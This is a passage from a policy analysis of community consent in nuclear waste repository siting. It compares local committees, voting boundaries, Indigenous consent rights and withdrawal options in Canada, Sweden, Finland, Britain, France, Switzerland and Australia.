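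Bergmans' team helped to design the process, so she is partly assessing her own work. Even so, a change to the facility's design is better evidence of influence than a survey showing that participants were satisfied. Such a change would be harder to make in a repository for spent fuel, where an opening for inspection could also let water through.

### Canada, Britain and France

In Canada, Ignace and South Bruce each had a community liaison committee during siting. The municipal councils appointed local people to the committees, which met in public to question outside speakers and staff from the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO). The NWMO covered the costs. The committees could advise but had no vote on whether their community was willing to host the repository. South Bruce's council went further by adopting 36 principles that the project had to meet and using NWMO money to hire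 consultants to review the NWMO's studies. This arrangement resembles Oskarshamn's, except that the NWMO, as the implementer, controlled the budget.

The UK government's 2018 siting policy makes the developer a member of the local body. A Community Partnership includes Nuclear Waste Services, the public body that would build the repository, at least one local authority and other local members. Nuclear Waste Services pays the partnership's running costs and up to £1 million a year for local projects, rising to £2.5 million once deep drilling starts. The project money funds things like village halls and training, which don't help residents check safety claims. To check those claims, a partnership can ask for outside experts' views on disputed technical questions. It cannot approve the repository, and only the local authorities can withdraw the area from the siting process. Four partnerships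 formed, and at least two have since closed. None had reached deep drilling by mid-2025, so these arrangements have not been tested on a full safety case.

France has local information committees at its main nuclear sites. Elected politicians make up at least half the members, and environmental groups and trade unions are also represented. The committee at Bure, where the French implementer Andra plans its repository, has a legal right to hold hearings and commission second opinions. The state and the waste producers each pay half its budget. In 2013 Geowatt, a Swiss firm working for the committee, concluded that the rock beneath the area held geothermal heat worth exploiting, which Andra had played down. A future society looking for that heat might drill into the waste. The committee has no veto, and the site did not change after the finding.

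### Does the developer's money buy agreement?

Critics say these bodies turn into advocates for the project. Members spend years with the implementer's staff and learn to discuss the repository in the implementer's terms, while committed opponents leave. In Nyköping, for example, several critical groups quit the municipality's reference group after realising that its main job was to pass on information about SKB's work.

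Even Oskarshamn is open to this criticism. Elam and Sundqvist, whose study SKB helped to fund, suggest that the municipality became perhaps SKB's "closest ally". By hosting SKB's laboratories and working so closely on one method, it made the alternatives seem less realistic. It set demanding conditions, but they concerned how to carry out SKB's plan well.

A community with no money can only believe the implementer or refuse the project. Refusing is legitimate, but a town that wants to understand the project before deciding needs money for staff and experts. Bergmans told the workshop that funding opposing groups and "counter-experts" had increased trust. Kaijser recommended encouraging "informed mistrust", with public funding for sceptics who want to investigate their concerns.

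Who can stop the payments seems to matter more than where the money came from. SKB's owners ultimately paid for Oskarshamn's advisers and for MKG through a compulsory levy, but SKB had no say over the grants, and MKG spent years arguing against SKB's canister. A Canadian or British body that depends on the developer for its budget has less protection, even if the developer behaves well. Belgium doesn't fit this view well, because its partnerships won design changes even though the waste agency funded them and was a member.

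State control has its own weakness, because the government ended MKG's funding. MKG had no paid staff by the time it and Östhammar's nature conservation society appealed against the repository permit in November 2024. A law guaranteeing a grant until the repository closes would give critics more security, though a later parliament could repeal it.

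## Who counts as the affected community?

A vote can show that a community consents only after someone has decided who may vote. The voters can't settle this themselves, because a ballot on who belongs would need its own list of voters. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The Canadian township of Ignace got a vote because it had volunteered, but some people who live closer to the site, and many who live downstream or along the road to it, say they should have had a vote too.

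Most countries start with existing administrative borders. In Sweden and Finland, the municipality that would contain the repository decides. This is simple, and nobody can accuse the implementer of drawing the border to suit itself. But traffic, groundwater and new workers all cross municipal borders.

### How the boundary decides the result

This table describes a vote on a repository in an invented country. Each row adds another group of voters to the ones above it.

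| Group added | Yes | No | Yes share so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host town | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Hamlets nearest the site | 10 | 40 | 68% |
| Regional service town | 2,700 | 3,300 | 48% |
| Towns downstream and on the transport route | 4,200 | 7,800 | 40% |
| Rest of the country | 6,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 60% |

A majority of voters supports the repository in the host town and in the country as a whole, but not in the region. The result depends on the boundary even though no voter's opinion changes, so anyone who sees an opinion poll before drawing the boundary can choose the result. Four in five voters in the hamlets object, but their votes barely affect any of the totals.

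Actual siting efforts have produced similar disagreements. The Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen approved a repository that its canton then rejected. In the 2008 Finnish survey, residents of Eurajoki tended to favour disposal at Olkiluoto, while those in neighbouring municipalities tended to oppose it. Cumbria's councils disagreed with one another in 2013, and Hokkaido's governor has opposed a search that municipalities on the island chose to join.

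### Twelve kilometres away

Melgund has no hosting agreement for the Canadian site. The community has 49 permanent residents and is 12 kilometres from the site, closer than either host community (21 and 43 kilometres), as Ekman reported in *‘It’s not a done deal’*.

Melgund has no municipal government. Ontario classes it as unorganized territory, where an elected board provides a few local services. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization made its agreements with governments that could run a decision process and sign a long-term contract, which left out the nearest residents.

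These residents have a lot at stake. In *From Proximity to Participation*, the Local Services Board of Melgund objects to the proposed withdrawal of about 17,600 hectares of public land where people hunt, fish and gather food. The board wants a compensation fund separate from Ignace's and a guarantee of property values within 15 kilometres of the site. In *Recommendations for Socio-Economic and Transportation Risk Mitigation*, it adds that Melgund has no fire, police or ambulance service of its own and that households depend on private wells. It also wants as much money for independent review as the host municipality gets.

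The residents' views on the repository are less clear. Melgund Recreation, Arts and Culture (2026), in *Structural Exclusion of Proximate Communities*, complained on their behalf that officials were treating Ignace's views as the consent of the whole region. Franta (2026), in *Dubious claim of “submission is submitted by and on behalf of residents”*, replied within hours that Melgund had never voted on the project, so the group had no mandate to speak for it. He also quoted a local opponent as admitting that "most of the people here are for it". The quotation is hearsay, but he is right that Melgund never voted, and a poll of 49 people would be cheap.

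Federal officials have since paid Melgund more attention. They held an information session there in April 2026, and the Impact Assessment Agency funded a local reading room, according to Melgund Recreation's *Melgund and Revell Area Nuclear Waste Managment Information Centre and Library*. Pat Daignault, who chairs the services board, told Ekman that it was nice to be recognised at last. The board also planned to hire a lawyer. By then the NWMO had chosen the site, so Melgund could ask for better terms but could not refuse.

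### Dryden and the cost of being useful

Dryden, a city of 7,344 people about 55 kilometres from the site, is not a host community but bases its claim on the services it provides. In its May 2026 submission, the City of Dryden (2026) said about 22,000 people rely on it for health care, shops and other services. They include residents of both host communities, Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation.

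In its *Socioeconomic Impact Statement* (2026), the City of Dryden expects the repository to create 600 to 700 direct jobs. The new workers would compete for scarce housing and use a hospital with 42 acute care beds, and local employers would have to match the repository's wages. The city concludes that the project would leave it worse off unless someone pays for the extra demand. Dryden would collect no property tax from the site because it is outside the city's borders (Prokopchuk, *Dryden could get over $460K as it negotiates nuclear agreement*). The NWMO agreed to cover up to C$462,208 of the city's costs for negotiating and related work. According to a report to the council, taking the money did not mean supporting the project.

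On 14 October 2026, with no agreement signed, Dryden announced that it would ask the federal Major Projects Office not to list the repository as a project of national interest. It did not say it opposed the repository itself. According to nuclear-news, Mayor Jack Harrison complained that the NWMO had not adequately addressed the effects on the city. A spokesperson for the office replied that a listed project would still have conditions to reduce or offset its effects. But Dryden has more bargaining power while approval is in doubt, so its objection to a faster process makes sense even if it would accept the repository on the right terms.

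Those terms could be expensive. Dryden wants the agreements with Ignace and South Bruce to set its minimum payment per resident. At Ignace's rate, that would come to:

C$170 million ÷ 1,200 residents × 7,344 residents ≈ C$1.04 billion by 2105.

South Bruce's terms would give about C$530 million over a longer period. The NWMO could probably absorb the higher figure, which is about 4 per cent of the repository's expected cost of C$26 billion. But Dryden also wants compensation for any damage that this minimum doesn't cover, and it is hard to see why a city that isn't hosting the repository should get the full host rate as well as its costs. A payment based on the measured strain on housing, roads and the hospital would be easier to defend.

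It is also unclear where to draw an economic boundary. Atikokan, about 85 kilometres from the site, passed a resolution in April declaring that the project could affect it. The final federal guidelines included Atikokan in the local service area, along with Dryden, Ignace, Kenora, Machin and Melgund, according to the Fort Frances Times' *Atikokan to be included in Nuclear Waste Management Organization impact studies*. The town's chief administrator said that the NWMO's tone had changed almost as soon as the council voted. Asking to be included evidently works, but a town with a council and paid staff can do so more easily than a community run by volunteers.

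### Downstream

Some Dryden residents would define the affected community by where water flows from the site. In *Opposed to bringing nuclear waste out of Southern Ontario into Northwestern Ontario*, a comment to the federal assessment, one resident asks why upstream Ignace got a vote when downstream Dryden did not. Water could carry contamination if the repository leaked, so its path is more relevant to the long-term hazard than a municipal border is.

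People in the region also have reason to worry about rivers. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Summary of Issues* records concern about the lasting health effects of mercury that Dryden's mill released.

But a watershed is very large. *Opposition to Nuclear Repository in Northwestern Ontario*, by local business owners, traces the water from the site through the English and Winnipeg rivers to Hudson Bay. Someone hundreds of kilometres downstream would receive a far more diluted dose than a household with a well beside the site. A watershed boundary would include everyone a leak could reach, regardless of how much it would harm them. Treaty rights would give another boundary, since the site is entirely within Treaty #3 territory, according to Grand Council Treaty #3's *Open Letter Invitation to the Prime Minister of Canada* (2026).

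### Along the highway

The NWMO expects to spend about 50 years moving spent fuel to the site, but it left long-distance transport out of its project description. Brennain Lloyd of Northwatch told Wawa-news that without transport there would be no burial project. The NWMO says on its *Regulatory process* page that separate regulations already protect people and the environment during transport.

The federal agency's draft guidelines of April 2026 did not settle the matter. *Comments on IAAC's Draft Integrated Tailored Impact Statement Guidelines* (2026) quotes a passage that excluded the highways because provinces and municipalities control them. Van Wyck's *Comment on the Draft Integrated Tailored Impact Statement Guidelines* (2026) welcomes another passage that required the NWMO to consider transport outside the site.

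The final guidelines compromise on transport. According to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Summary of the Integrated Guidelines* (2026), the NWMO must assess the effects of transport around the site and along Highway 17 between Dryden and Ignace. For the rest of the journey, it must produce an updated plan that covers packaging, emergency response and route selection. Opponents who reported that the agency had refused to exclude long-distance transport were only partly right.

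The agency has a practical reason for stopping there. The NWMO has not fixed the full route, and people commenting on the project were still unsure whether the fuel would travel by road or rail. Towns along the eventual route will therefore learn they are on it long after the hosts have agreed to the project.

Not all potentially affected communities want to stop the repository. Two associations of northern Ontario municipalities welcomed the start of the listing process in June and used it to ask for wider, safer highways, according to Wawa-news' *Federal Review of DGR Highlights Need for Highway 11 and Highway 17* (2026). They also insisted on rigorous review and Indigenous consultation before any final decision.

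### The British and Swiss boundaries

The UK government's 2018 policy draws the boundary in two steps. The search area, where the developer may look for a site, consists of whole electoral wards, the small districts that elect local councillors. Once the developer has a specific proposal, it identifies a smaller "potential host community". This consists of the wards that contain any of the following:

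- the surface or underground works;
- related development, or land needed to reduce the project's effects;
- transport links from the site to the nearest port, railway or main road;
- direct physical effects of investigating, building or operating the facility.

Only people in these wards take part in the final test of public support, which may be a referendum, a poll or a formal consultation. The rule defines the community by the project's effects rather than by council borders. If Ontario had used it, Melgund would have had a strong claim to vote, and Ignace a weak one unless the NWMO put related facilities there. The rule also sets a firm cutoff along the transport route, so residents of a village on the access road can vote but residents of a town further along the main road cannot.

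The larger councils keep a separate power to withdraw. *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Lincolnshire County Council used it, which left parts of west Cumbria as the only areas under consideration. Officials there are looking at rock beneath the seabed and at land near Seascale and Haverigg. Nobody lives above an undersea repository, so the voters would mostly be people near its entrance and access roads.

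Switzerland defines the affected community more broadly, as a siting region that includes the municipalities above the suitable rock and those where the surface buildings could go. The authorities can add other municipalities that have a good reason to be involved. Each region has a conference of municipal representatives, local groups and residents, which advises on matters such as where to put the surface buildings. In 2022 Nagra, the organisation responsible for disposing of Switzerland's nuclear waste, proposed Nördlich Lägern, close to the German border, as the site. German municipalities take part in that region's conference.

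Including a foreign village is easier when the conference has no veto. The federal government and parliament decide on the licence, and Swiss voters can demand a national referendum on it. The German neighbours can argue about where the buildings go but have no vote on whether Switzerland builds the repository.

### Who should be able to say no?

The nearest residents arguably deserve the most weight because their losses are the largest and most certain. They will live with the blasting, the trucks and the closed land whether or not a canister ever leaks. Any large electorate would also outvote them. If Melgund voted together with Dryden, its 49 residents would make up less than 1 per cent of the combined population. Only a separate vote would let them affect the outcome, but it would also let about 25 people block a national project.

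The argument for including everyone who bears risk is that nobody should be able to take payment for putting a neighbour at risk. A host community is paid to accept a hazard that it shares with people who get nothing, so its consent is poor evidence that they would agree. But this principle also includes people who want the repository built, such as residents of the towns that store the spent fuel now, who would continue to bear its risk if the repository were refused.

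Each additional veto also makes agreement less likely. Suppose that each community has an 80 per cent chance of saying yes and decides independently. For the six places named in the Canadian guidelines, the chance that all of them agree is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26 per cent.

Real communities influence one another, so the true chance could well be higher. But a community that knows its consent is the last one needed can demand far more than its losses, and others may delay their answers to be last.

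People should have different rights according to what they stand to lose. Those who would live beside the repository should have their own vote, even if their area has no municipal government. A service town such as Dryden needs a guaranteed payment for its extra costs, and towns on the transport route need trained emergency crews and a say in how the fuel is moved. A government should set these rights before the search for a site begins, because any boundary drawn after it knows who supports the project will look like an attempt to determine the outcome.

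## Whose consent counts on Indigenous land?

First Nations have constitutional rights in the land around the Canadian repository site, which puts them in a stronger legal position than a neighbouring town such as Dryden. Both can ask for money or a vote because the project would affect them, but a First Nation can also take the government to court for ignoring rights it held long before anyone proposed a repository. Canadian courts regularly enforce a right to be consulted but have been much more reluctant to recognise a right to refuse. In October 2026, an appeal court offered little support for a right to refuse.

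### Consultation and consent

Twenty-four chiefs signed Treaty #3, which covers the site, in 1873 on behalf of about 4,000 Anishinaabe people, according to Eagle Lake First Nation's court filing, *Notice of Application* (2024). Section 35 of Canada's Constitution Act, 1982 protects treaty rights, such as hunting and fishing, and rights that come from Indigenous peoples' earlier use of the land. Each nation holds these rights collectively, and they can extend far beyond its reserve.

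The Crown, meaning the federal or provincial government, has a duty to consult a First Nation before doing anything that might harm that nation's rights. The duty applies even if the nation has not proved its rights in court. How much the Crown must consult depends on how strong the claim is and how serious the harm could be, a test the Supreme Court set out in a 2004 case brought by the Haida Nation. Sometimes the Crown must change its plans to reduce the harm. But if it has consulted properly, it can usually go ahead without the nation's agreement.

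Free, prior and informed consent is a more demanding standard. It comes from the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and requires an answer given without pressure, before the decision, by people who know what they are agreeing to. Under Article 29, states must ensure that nobody stores or disposes of hazardous materials on Indigenous peoples' lands without their consent. In 2021, Canada's Parliament passed a law on implementing the declaration, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether that law made the declaration enforceable.

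The NWMO had already gone further than the courts by promising, in its 2019 reconciliation policy, to seek the free, prior and informed consent of "impacted Indigenous peoples" before developing a repository. Eagle Lake quotes the policy in its filing. A policy is less secure than a law, but a similar promise by another company had real consequences a few months later.

### Saugeen votes no

Ontario Power Generation (OPG) wanted to bury 200,000 cubic metres of low- and intermediate-level waste at the Bruce nuclear site, 680 metres down and one kilometre from the shore of Lake Huron. In 2013, OPG promised not to build the repository without the support of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation. Biidaabinokwe and Waasekom (2020), two members of the nation, campaigned on behalf of the lake before the nation voted on the plan.

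Members aged 16 and over could vote by mail, online or in person, according to Windspeaker, an Indigenous news outlet. They voted on whether they supported the project as the permanent solution for this waste in their territory. The count on 31 January 2020 was 1,058 against (86 per cent) and 170 in favour, with four spoiled ballots.

OPG kept its promise. OPG spokesperson Fred Kuntz said the company had followed the nation's process and would not proceed (CKNX News Today, *Saugeen Ojibway Nation votes no on deep geologic repository at Bruce Power*, 2020). OPG then began looking for another solution (World Nuclear News, *OPG to explore alternatives to deep geologic repository*, 2020).

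The vote is hard to reconcile with the theory that people who live beside reactors come to accept nuclear waste, because Saugeen members had lived near the Bruce reactors for decades. But Eurajoki's council had accepted its reactors, and people may feel differently about a nuclear plant if nobody asked for their consent.

The nation's second decision, on the spent fuel repository, never came to a vote. Its leaders had told members that before a vote they needed to present the terms of a possible agreement, covering both a repository in their territory and one elsewhere, but the NWMO chose the other site before the nation decided. In a statement carried by Bayshore Broadcasting, the nation's chiefs called this "an historic victory" for self-determination, but accused the NWMO of "making decisions behind closed doors". They also credited the NWMO's consent requirement to decades of campaigning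 by their people.

### What Wabigoon Lake agreed to

The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation has about 1,100 members. They could vote online from 15 October to 16 November 2024, or in person at the band office on 14 November or in Winnipeg on 16 November. An outside company ran the vote. Chief Clayton Wetelainen called the result "overwhelming" but would not give the numbers, according to NWO Newswatch's *Wabigoon Lake gave an ‘overwhelming’ yes, chief says* (2024). He said only that the yes share was higher than the nearly 78 per cent in Ignace's community poll.

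About a year later, the NWMO's description of the project for the federal assessment stated that 87.4 per cent of the members who took part were willing to proceed, as quoted in Franta (2026), *Comments on community hosting willingness as measured by a vote*. Without a turnout figure, nobody outside the nation can tell whether this means 200 people or 900. A First Nation has no obligation to publish its ballots for outsiders, but the NWMO relies on this vote as evidence of consent, so it has good reason to ask the nation for permission to publish the turnout.

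Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation (2024) described its members' vote as a yes to further study only, which is less than the word "host" suggests. The headline of the NWMO's announcement, *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation confirms it is a willing host community* (2024), is easier to misread, although the text below it says that the nation supports "moving forward to the next phase". The NWMO's *Initial Project Description* (2025) again calls the nation's people "willing and informed hosts". They may well be willing to host a repository that passes their tests, but they haven't yet said that this one does.

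Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation expects to answer that question through its own approval process. When the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) chose the site, the nation said that the project could continue only if it could be proven to be safe and to protect Anishinaabe values. The NWMO seems to accept that the nation can refuse, since it describes the process on its website as reflecting the nation's "authority to review and decide on development within its territory".

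This gives Wabigoon Lake a second decision after the detailed evidence arrives, which Eurajoki never had. But the nation's terms with the NWMO are not public, so it is unclear how they deal with an outright refusal. It is also unclear whether the federal government would treat a refusal as final.

### Other nations in the same territory

The chiefs of Grand Council Treaty #3, the political organisation of the treaty's First Nations, unanimously passed a resolution against the repository in October 2024, according to an opponents' statement in Wawa-news (2026). Wabigoon Lake was already voting that month. Elders had issued a declaration in 2011 against storing nuclear waste anywhere in the territory, and the Grand Council still supports it.

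In June 2026, after the federal government proposed listing the repository as a project of national interest, Grand Chief Francis Kavanaugh wrote to the prime minister. He asked the government to consult and to respect Manito Aki Inakonigaawin, the treaty nation's law on the use of land and resources. Wawa-news' *WTNFN Expresses Support for Grand Council Treaty #3* (2026) quotes his warning that "Canada cannot legislate itself out of its constitutional duties". He preferred discussion to litigation but said that the Grand Council was considering its legal options.

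The disagreement is partly about which body holds the right to decide. The case for a collective decision is that the chiefs signed one treaty together and that water from the site flows through land other signatories use. But Wabigoon Lake spent more than a decade studying a project in its own territory, and letting its neighbours overrule 1,100 people on whether even to assess the site would be hard to reconcile with self-determination. The neighbours have a better case for a say over final approval, because by then the assessment should show how the repository could affect the water they share.

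Other organisations want to extend the requirement further. The Assembly of First Nations, the national body of First Nations leaders, urged the NWMO to obtain consent from "all impacted First Nations", including those on the transport routes and in the same watershed, according to Policy Options (2025). On Canada Day 2026, Anishinabek Nation (2026), a political organisation of First Nations in Ontario, refused consent to transport through its territory and cited Article 29. That article covers storage and disposal, so it doesn't obviously apply to a truck passing through. Article 32, which covers projects affecting Indigenous lands, looks like a better basis for the claim.

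### Eagle Lake asks to be a host

Eagle Lake First Nation says the site is in its territory too. It went to the Federal Court on 20 December 2024, about three weeks after the NWMO announced the site. It has asked the court to cancel the site selection and order the NWMO to make the First Nation a host, or at least to require the NWMO to negotiate for its consent.

Eagle Lake's argument starts from its shared history with Wabigoon Lake. The two were one nation when Treaty #3 was signed and are believed to have separated politically in 1932. They have never cleanly divided their hunting and fishing areas, and many families have members in both. Eagle Lake says that it met the NWMO at least ten times from 2017 and repeatedly asked for host status, but that the NWMO refused without giving reasons or explaining its criteria. It believes the NWMO left it out because it expected Eagle Lake to say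 no.

According to the filing, Eagle Lake's reserve is 79 kilometres from the site, "only marginally farther" than the two hosts. That is an overstatement, because the reserve is nearly twice as far away as Ignace and almost four times as far as Wabigoon Lake. A comparison with the other finalist site is more persuasive. There, the NWMO dealt with both First Nations in the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, although one had a reserve farther from the proposed site than Eagle Lake's is from the chosen one. If that is right, the NWMO can't easily defend excluding Eagle Lake on distance alone.

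The NWMO treats Eagle Lake as a "potentially affected Indigenous group". *Response to Correspondence Regarding the Deep Geological Repository Project* (2026), the NWMO's letter to the chief and council, offers meetings, studies of how the nation uses the land and a part in planning protective measures. It adds that the NWMO invited the nation in July 2025 to take part in the assessment and received no reply. This is a serious offer of consultation, but it doesn't include the power to refuse that Wabigoon Lake had in 2024.

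Franta objects that Eagle Lake's leaders sued without asking their members, and he reproduces a social media post by a member who disagrees with them. Eagle Lake admits that it has held no vote and taken no formal position on the repository, but says it would have held a referendum if the NWMO had recognised it as a host. A hurried poll at Eagle Lake would not be equivalent to the vote at Wabigoon Lake, where members had years to prepare and their decision counted. But Eagle Lake has only about 675 registered members, and its leaders would be in a stronger position if they knew what those members wanted.

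Chief Bernadette Wabange told NWO Newswatch that Eagle Lake's dispute was with the NWMO and the government, not with its neighbours. But Wabigoon Lake has become a respondent, according to Canadian Lawyer's page on *Eagle Lake First Nation v. The Attorney General of Canada et al*. This would give Wabigoon Lake a chance to defend its own role. The page lists a hearing for August 2025, but Eagle Lake's lawyer, Kate Kempton, told The Narwhal in January 2026 that the court had not set a date.

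Kempton asked federal authorities in October 2025 to suspend the assessment until the court ruled. She argued that judges find it harder to stop a project as more money goes into it. The Impact Assessment Agency replied that only the NWMO could now suspend the time limit. Eagle Lake has since taken part in the assessment, meeting the agency in April and asking for the environmental studies already completed at the site, according to Eagle Lake First Nation (2026). The case still appears to be undecided.

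### The Kebaowek rulings

Part of Eagle Lake's case relies on the claim that Canada's 2021 law made the UN declaration enforceable. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected that claim on 16 October 2026 in a dispute about a different facility, a shallow disposal site for low-level waste at the Chalk River laboratories in eastern Ontario. Kebaowek First Nation had challenged the January 2024 approval of that facility by the CNSC, Canada's nuclear regulator.

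Kebaowek won the first round in 2025, when the Federal Court found that the CNSC should have considered the declaration in judging whether consultation had been adequate. The judge ordered the CNSC's staff and the developer, Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, to consult further by 30 September 2026, with the aim of reaching agreement. She left the approval itself in place (McMillan, *Federal Court Of Appeal Rules Federal UNDRIP Law Does Not Incorporate UNDRIP*, 2026). She treated consent as a right to a more thorough process, not a power to refuse (Fasken, *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto*, 2025).

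The appeal court unanimously overturned the decision. Its reasoning had three main parts:

- **The 2021 law is a plan for future action.** It requires the government to bring Canadian law into line with the declaration over time. It does not make the declaration's articles part of Canadian law now.
- **The CNSC is not responsible for that work.** The duty falls on the "Government of Canada", and the court held that this does not include a regulator with a narrow mandate over nuclear matters.
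- **The CNSC owed Kebaowek only limited consultation.** The government took the Chalk River land in the 1940s, the nation's title claim doesn't cover it, and the court found no new harm beyond the original taking.

JFK Law's *UNDRIP’s Promise Deferred* (2026) criticises the last part in particular for letting past dispossession justify weaker protection today. It also argues that there is a gap in accountability, because the CNSC can authorise a project on the Crown's behalf without having to apply the Crown's commitments under the declaration. Cassels, the firm that represented the developer, stresses that the existing duty to consult remains.

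The court also suggested, without deciding, that Article 29 may apply only to land that Indigenous peoples currently own or possess. The repository site is on public land, so if later courts adopt that reading, the article may not protect even Wabigoon Lake there.

For now, the power to refuse a repository in Canada depends mainly on promises. OPG's promise protected Saugeen, and the NWMO's policy and contract protect Wabigoon Lake. Eagle Lake has no such contract, so it has to rely on the duty to consult, on fair procedure and on holding the NWMO to its published policy. The ruling damages only one of Eagle Lake's arguments, and the community has a stronger claim to thorough consultation than Kebaowek had if it can show that its members use the land now and that the repository would cause new harm.

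The ruling also leaves open what the declaration requires of cabinet, which would decide whether to list the repository as a project of national interest. The term "Government of Canada" fits cabinet much more clearly than it fits a nuclear regulator.

The Supreme Court may change this. In 2024 it remarked that the 2021 law had incorporated the declaration into Canada's "positive law", which is hard to reconcile with the October ruling. It has agreed to hear *Gitxaala*, a case about a similar law in British Columbia. The hearing is expected in 2027, according to *Kebaowek* (2026) by Torys, which represents the NWMO against Eagle Lake. A win for the Gitxaala Nation would not automatically settle the federal question, because British Columbia law also requires courts to read provincial laws consistently with the declaration, and federal law has no equivalent rule. Kebaowek First Nation has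 until mid-December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear its case.

A First Nation can also delay a project on grounds unrelated to consent. Earlier in 2026, Kebaowek and three environmental groups won a separate appeal over the Chalk River facility's effect on species at risk (Kuijper Dickson, 2026, *Court rejects CNL’s appeal of previous species-at-risk ruling*). The court sent the wildlife permit back to the minister for a new decision.

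### Kimba and the Barngarla

An Australian case shows how an excluded people can win without a right of consent. The federal government wanted to dispose of low-level waste, and temporarily store intermediate-level waste, on farmland near Kimba in South Australia. The district council held a ballot in 2019, and voters backed the plan by 452 to 282. The Barngarla people hold native title, a legal recognition of traditional rights, over much of the surrounding region, but most of them lived outside the district and so could not vote. They sued the council for racial discrimination and lost, both at trial and on appeal.

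The Barngarla organised their own ballot, in which all 83 voters said no. Adding those votes to the council's ballot would not have changed the outcome:

452 ÷ (452 + 282 + 83) ≈ 55 per cent in favour.

Being allowed to vote in the municipal ballot would therefore have given the Barngarla a say but no power to stop the project. To have that power, they needed a separate decision of their own, like the one Wabigoon Lake had and Eagle Lake wants.

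The minister chose the Kimba site in 2021. In July 2023 Australia's Federal Court set his decision aside because a reasonable observer might think he had made up his mind before he considered the Barngarla's objections. The government abandoned the site the following month. Eagle Lake similarly alleges that the NWMO decided in advance which nations to listen to. Eagle Lake still has to prove this, and a Canadian court may not hold an industry-funded organisation to the standard that an Australian court applied to a minister.

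## When can a community withdraw, and can it bind later generations?

A host community can usually withdraw from the siting process for years, but that option tends to end long before any waste arrives. Eurajoki, in Finland, gave up its veto more than 26 years before its repository was ready for spent fuel. Residents who grow up after the option ends must rely on the regulator, the courts and any contract their predecessors signed. People born thousands of years from now will never have had the option to withdraw.

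### Exits in law

Sweden's government may permit a nuclear facility only if the council of the municipality where it will stand has approved it, according to Kärnavfallsrådet's *The licensing process*. Kärnavfallsrådet is the government's advisory council on nuclear waste. The government can override a refusal for waste storage and disposal, but the conditions are narrow:

- The facility must be exceptionally important to the nation.
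- There must be no other site that the government considers more suitable.
- There must be no suitable site on offer in another municipality that is likely to accept it.

The same council, then called KASAM, concluded in *The Municipalities* (2004) that the industry and the state could hardly solve the waste problem without the municipality's permission.

Because of the third condition, the strength of one municipality's veto depends on whether others are still willing to host the repository. While Oskarshamn was also a willing candidate, the government could hardly have forced the repository on Östhammar. If every other suitable municipality had dropped out, the last one would have had the weakest veto.

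Finland's veto at the Decision-in-Principle has no such exception. In *Local Community Involvement*, Eurajoki's mayor, Lakaniemi, counts this veto among the most important parts of the Nuclear Energy Act. His slides also show that the municipality later issues a construction permit and gives a statement on the operating licence, but neither step reopens the question of whether to host.

### Exits by promise

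No Canadian statute gave Ignace a veto. Its right of withdrawal came from the national policy of seeking willing hosts and from a contract, NWMO and the Township of Ignace's *Hosting Agreement*, which both sides signed in March 2024. The contract covers four ways in which the project might not go ahead there:

- **Ignace says no.** The NWMO pays C$5 million and lets the township buy a local information centre for C$1.
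- **Ignace says yes, but the NWMO goes elsewhere.** The NWMO pays C$8 million and makes the same offer on the building.
- **Ignace doesn't answer by 30 September 2024.** The NWMO may treat this as a no.
- **The NWMO selects the site and later abandons it.** The two sides negotiate a payment of at most C$6.6 million towards unfinished projects and winding-down costs.

The list has no equivalent for a township that agrees and later changes its mind. The agreement runs until the NWMO finishes monitoring the repository, which it expects to do in 2174, and the township cannot end it early on its own.

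By saying yes, Ignace also agreed to support the NWMO's applications and not to back anyone who opposes them, including its own residents. It may still make truthful criticisms to a regulator, but it may not tell the public that it doesn't support the project, even after the agreement ends.

The NWMO can reasonably want some protection, because it is about to spend billions of dollars on a project that a new council could be elected on a promise to stop. That risk justifies limits on obstruction. It is much harder to justify preventing a council elected in 2100 from telling its voters that it thinks the project was a mistake.

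The UK government's 2018 policy also relies on a promise, since a later government could change it without asking Parliament to repeal anything. Local authorities can withdraw their area at any time until the test of public support. If residents support the repository, the area loses its right to withdraw, and if they don't, the process ends there. The test is supposed to come after deep drilling and before the developer seeks final permission to build, so residents should know a good deal about the local geology by then.

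This table puts the exits on one timeline:

| Host | Exit opens | Exit closes | First waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurajoki | May 1999, when Posiva applies | January 2000, with the council's vote | Late 2026 at the earliest |
| Östhammar | 1995, when SKB approaches it | October 2020, with the council's vote | End of the 2030s |
| Ignace | By 2012, when it joins the search | July 2024, when it declares itself willing | 2043 |
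| Wabigoon Lake | When it joins the search | After its own approval process, date unknown | 2043 |
| A British community | When it joins the search | At the test of public support | Unknown |

Three municipalities have given up their option to withdraw, and only Östhammar waited until the regulator had reviewed the full application. Wabigoon Lake could have the best-timed option of all if it can refuse under its own process.

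### The law changed in 2026

The next Swedish community asked to host a repository may have to decide earlier than Östhammar did. A new act, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om regeringens godkännande av kärntekniska anläggningar* (2026), lets a developer ask for the government's approval before the main licensing begins. It took effect on 17 June. According to the bill, Regeringen's *En mer ändamålsenlig prövning av kärntekniska anläggningar* (2026), this approval replaces the government's later decision under the Environmental Code.

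The municipality must still agree, and its consent is valid for five years. The government must also adopt a plan for the site that lasts between five and fifteen years. The government needs the municipality's agreement to adopt or change this plan, but only has to ask for the municipality's opinion before extending it by five years.

The government has to find that a repository's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and that the site is acceptable for emergency planning, before the detailed safety case is made. This order is close to Finland's, with the same advantage for the developer and the same drawback for the host.

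In *Nu tar vi nästa steg för ny kärnkraft*, the Sweden Democrat politicians Nyberg and Bäckström Johansson defend the change. They argue that an early answer gives local democracy real weight and reduces uncertainty for both residents and investors. They also point to 20 million kronor a year, until 2030, to help municipalities prepare. The money is useful, but a municipality would still have to answer before the regulator has done its safety review.

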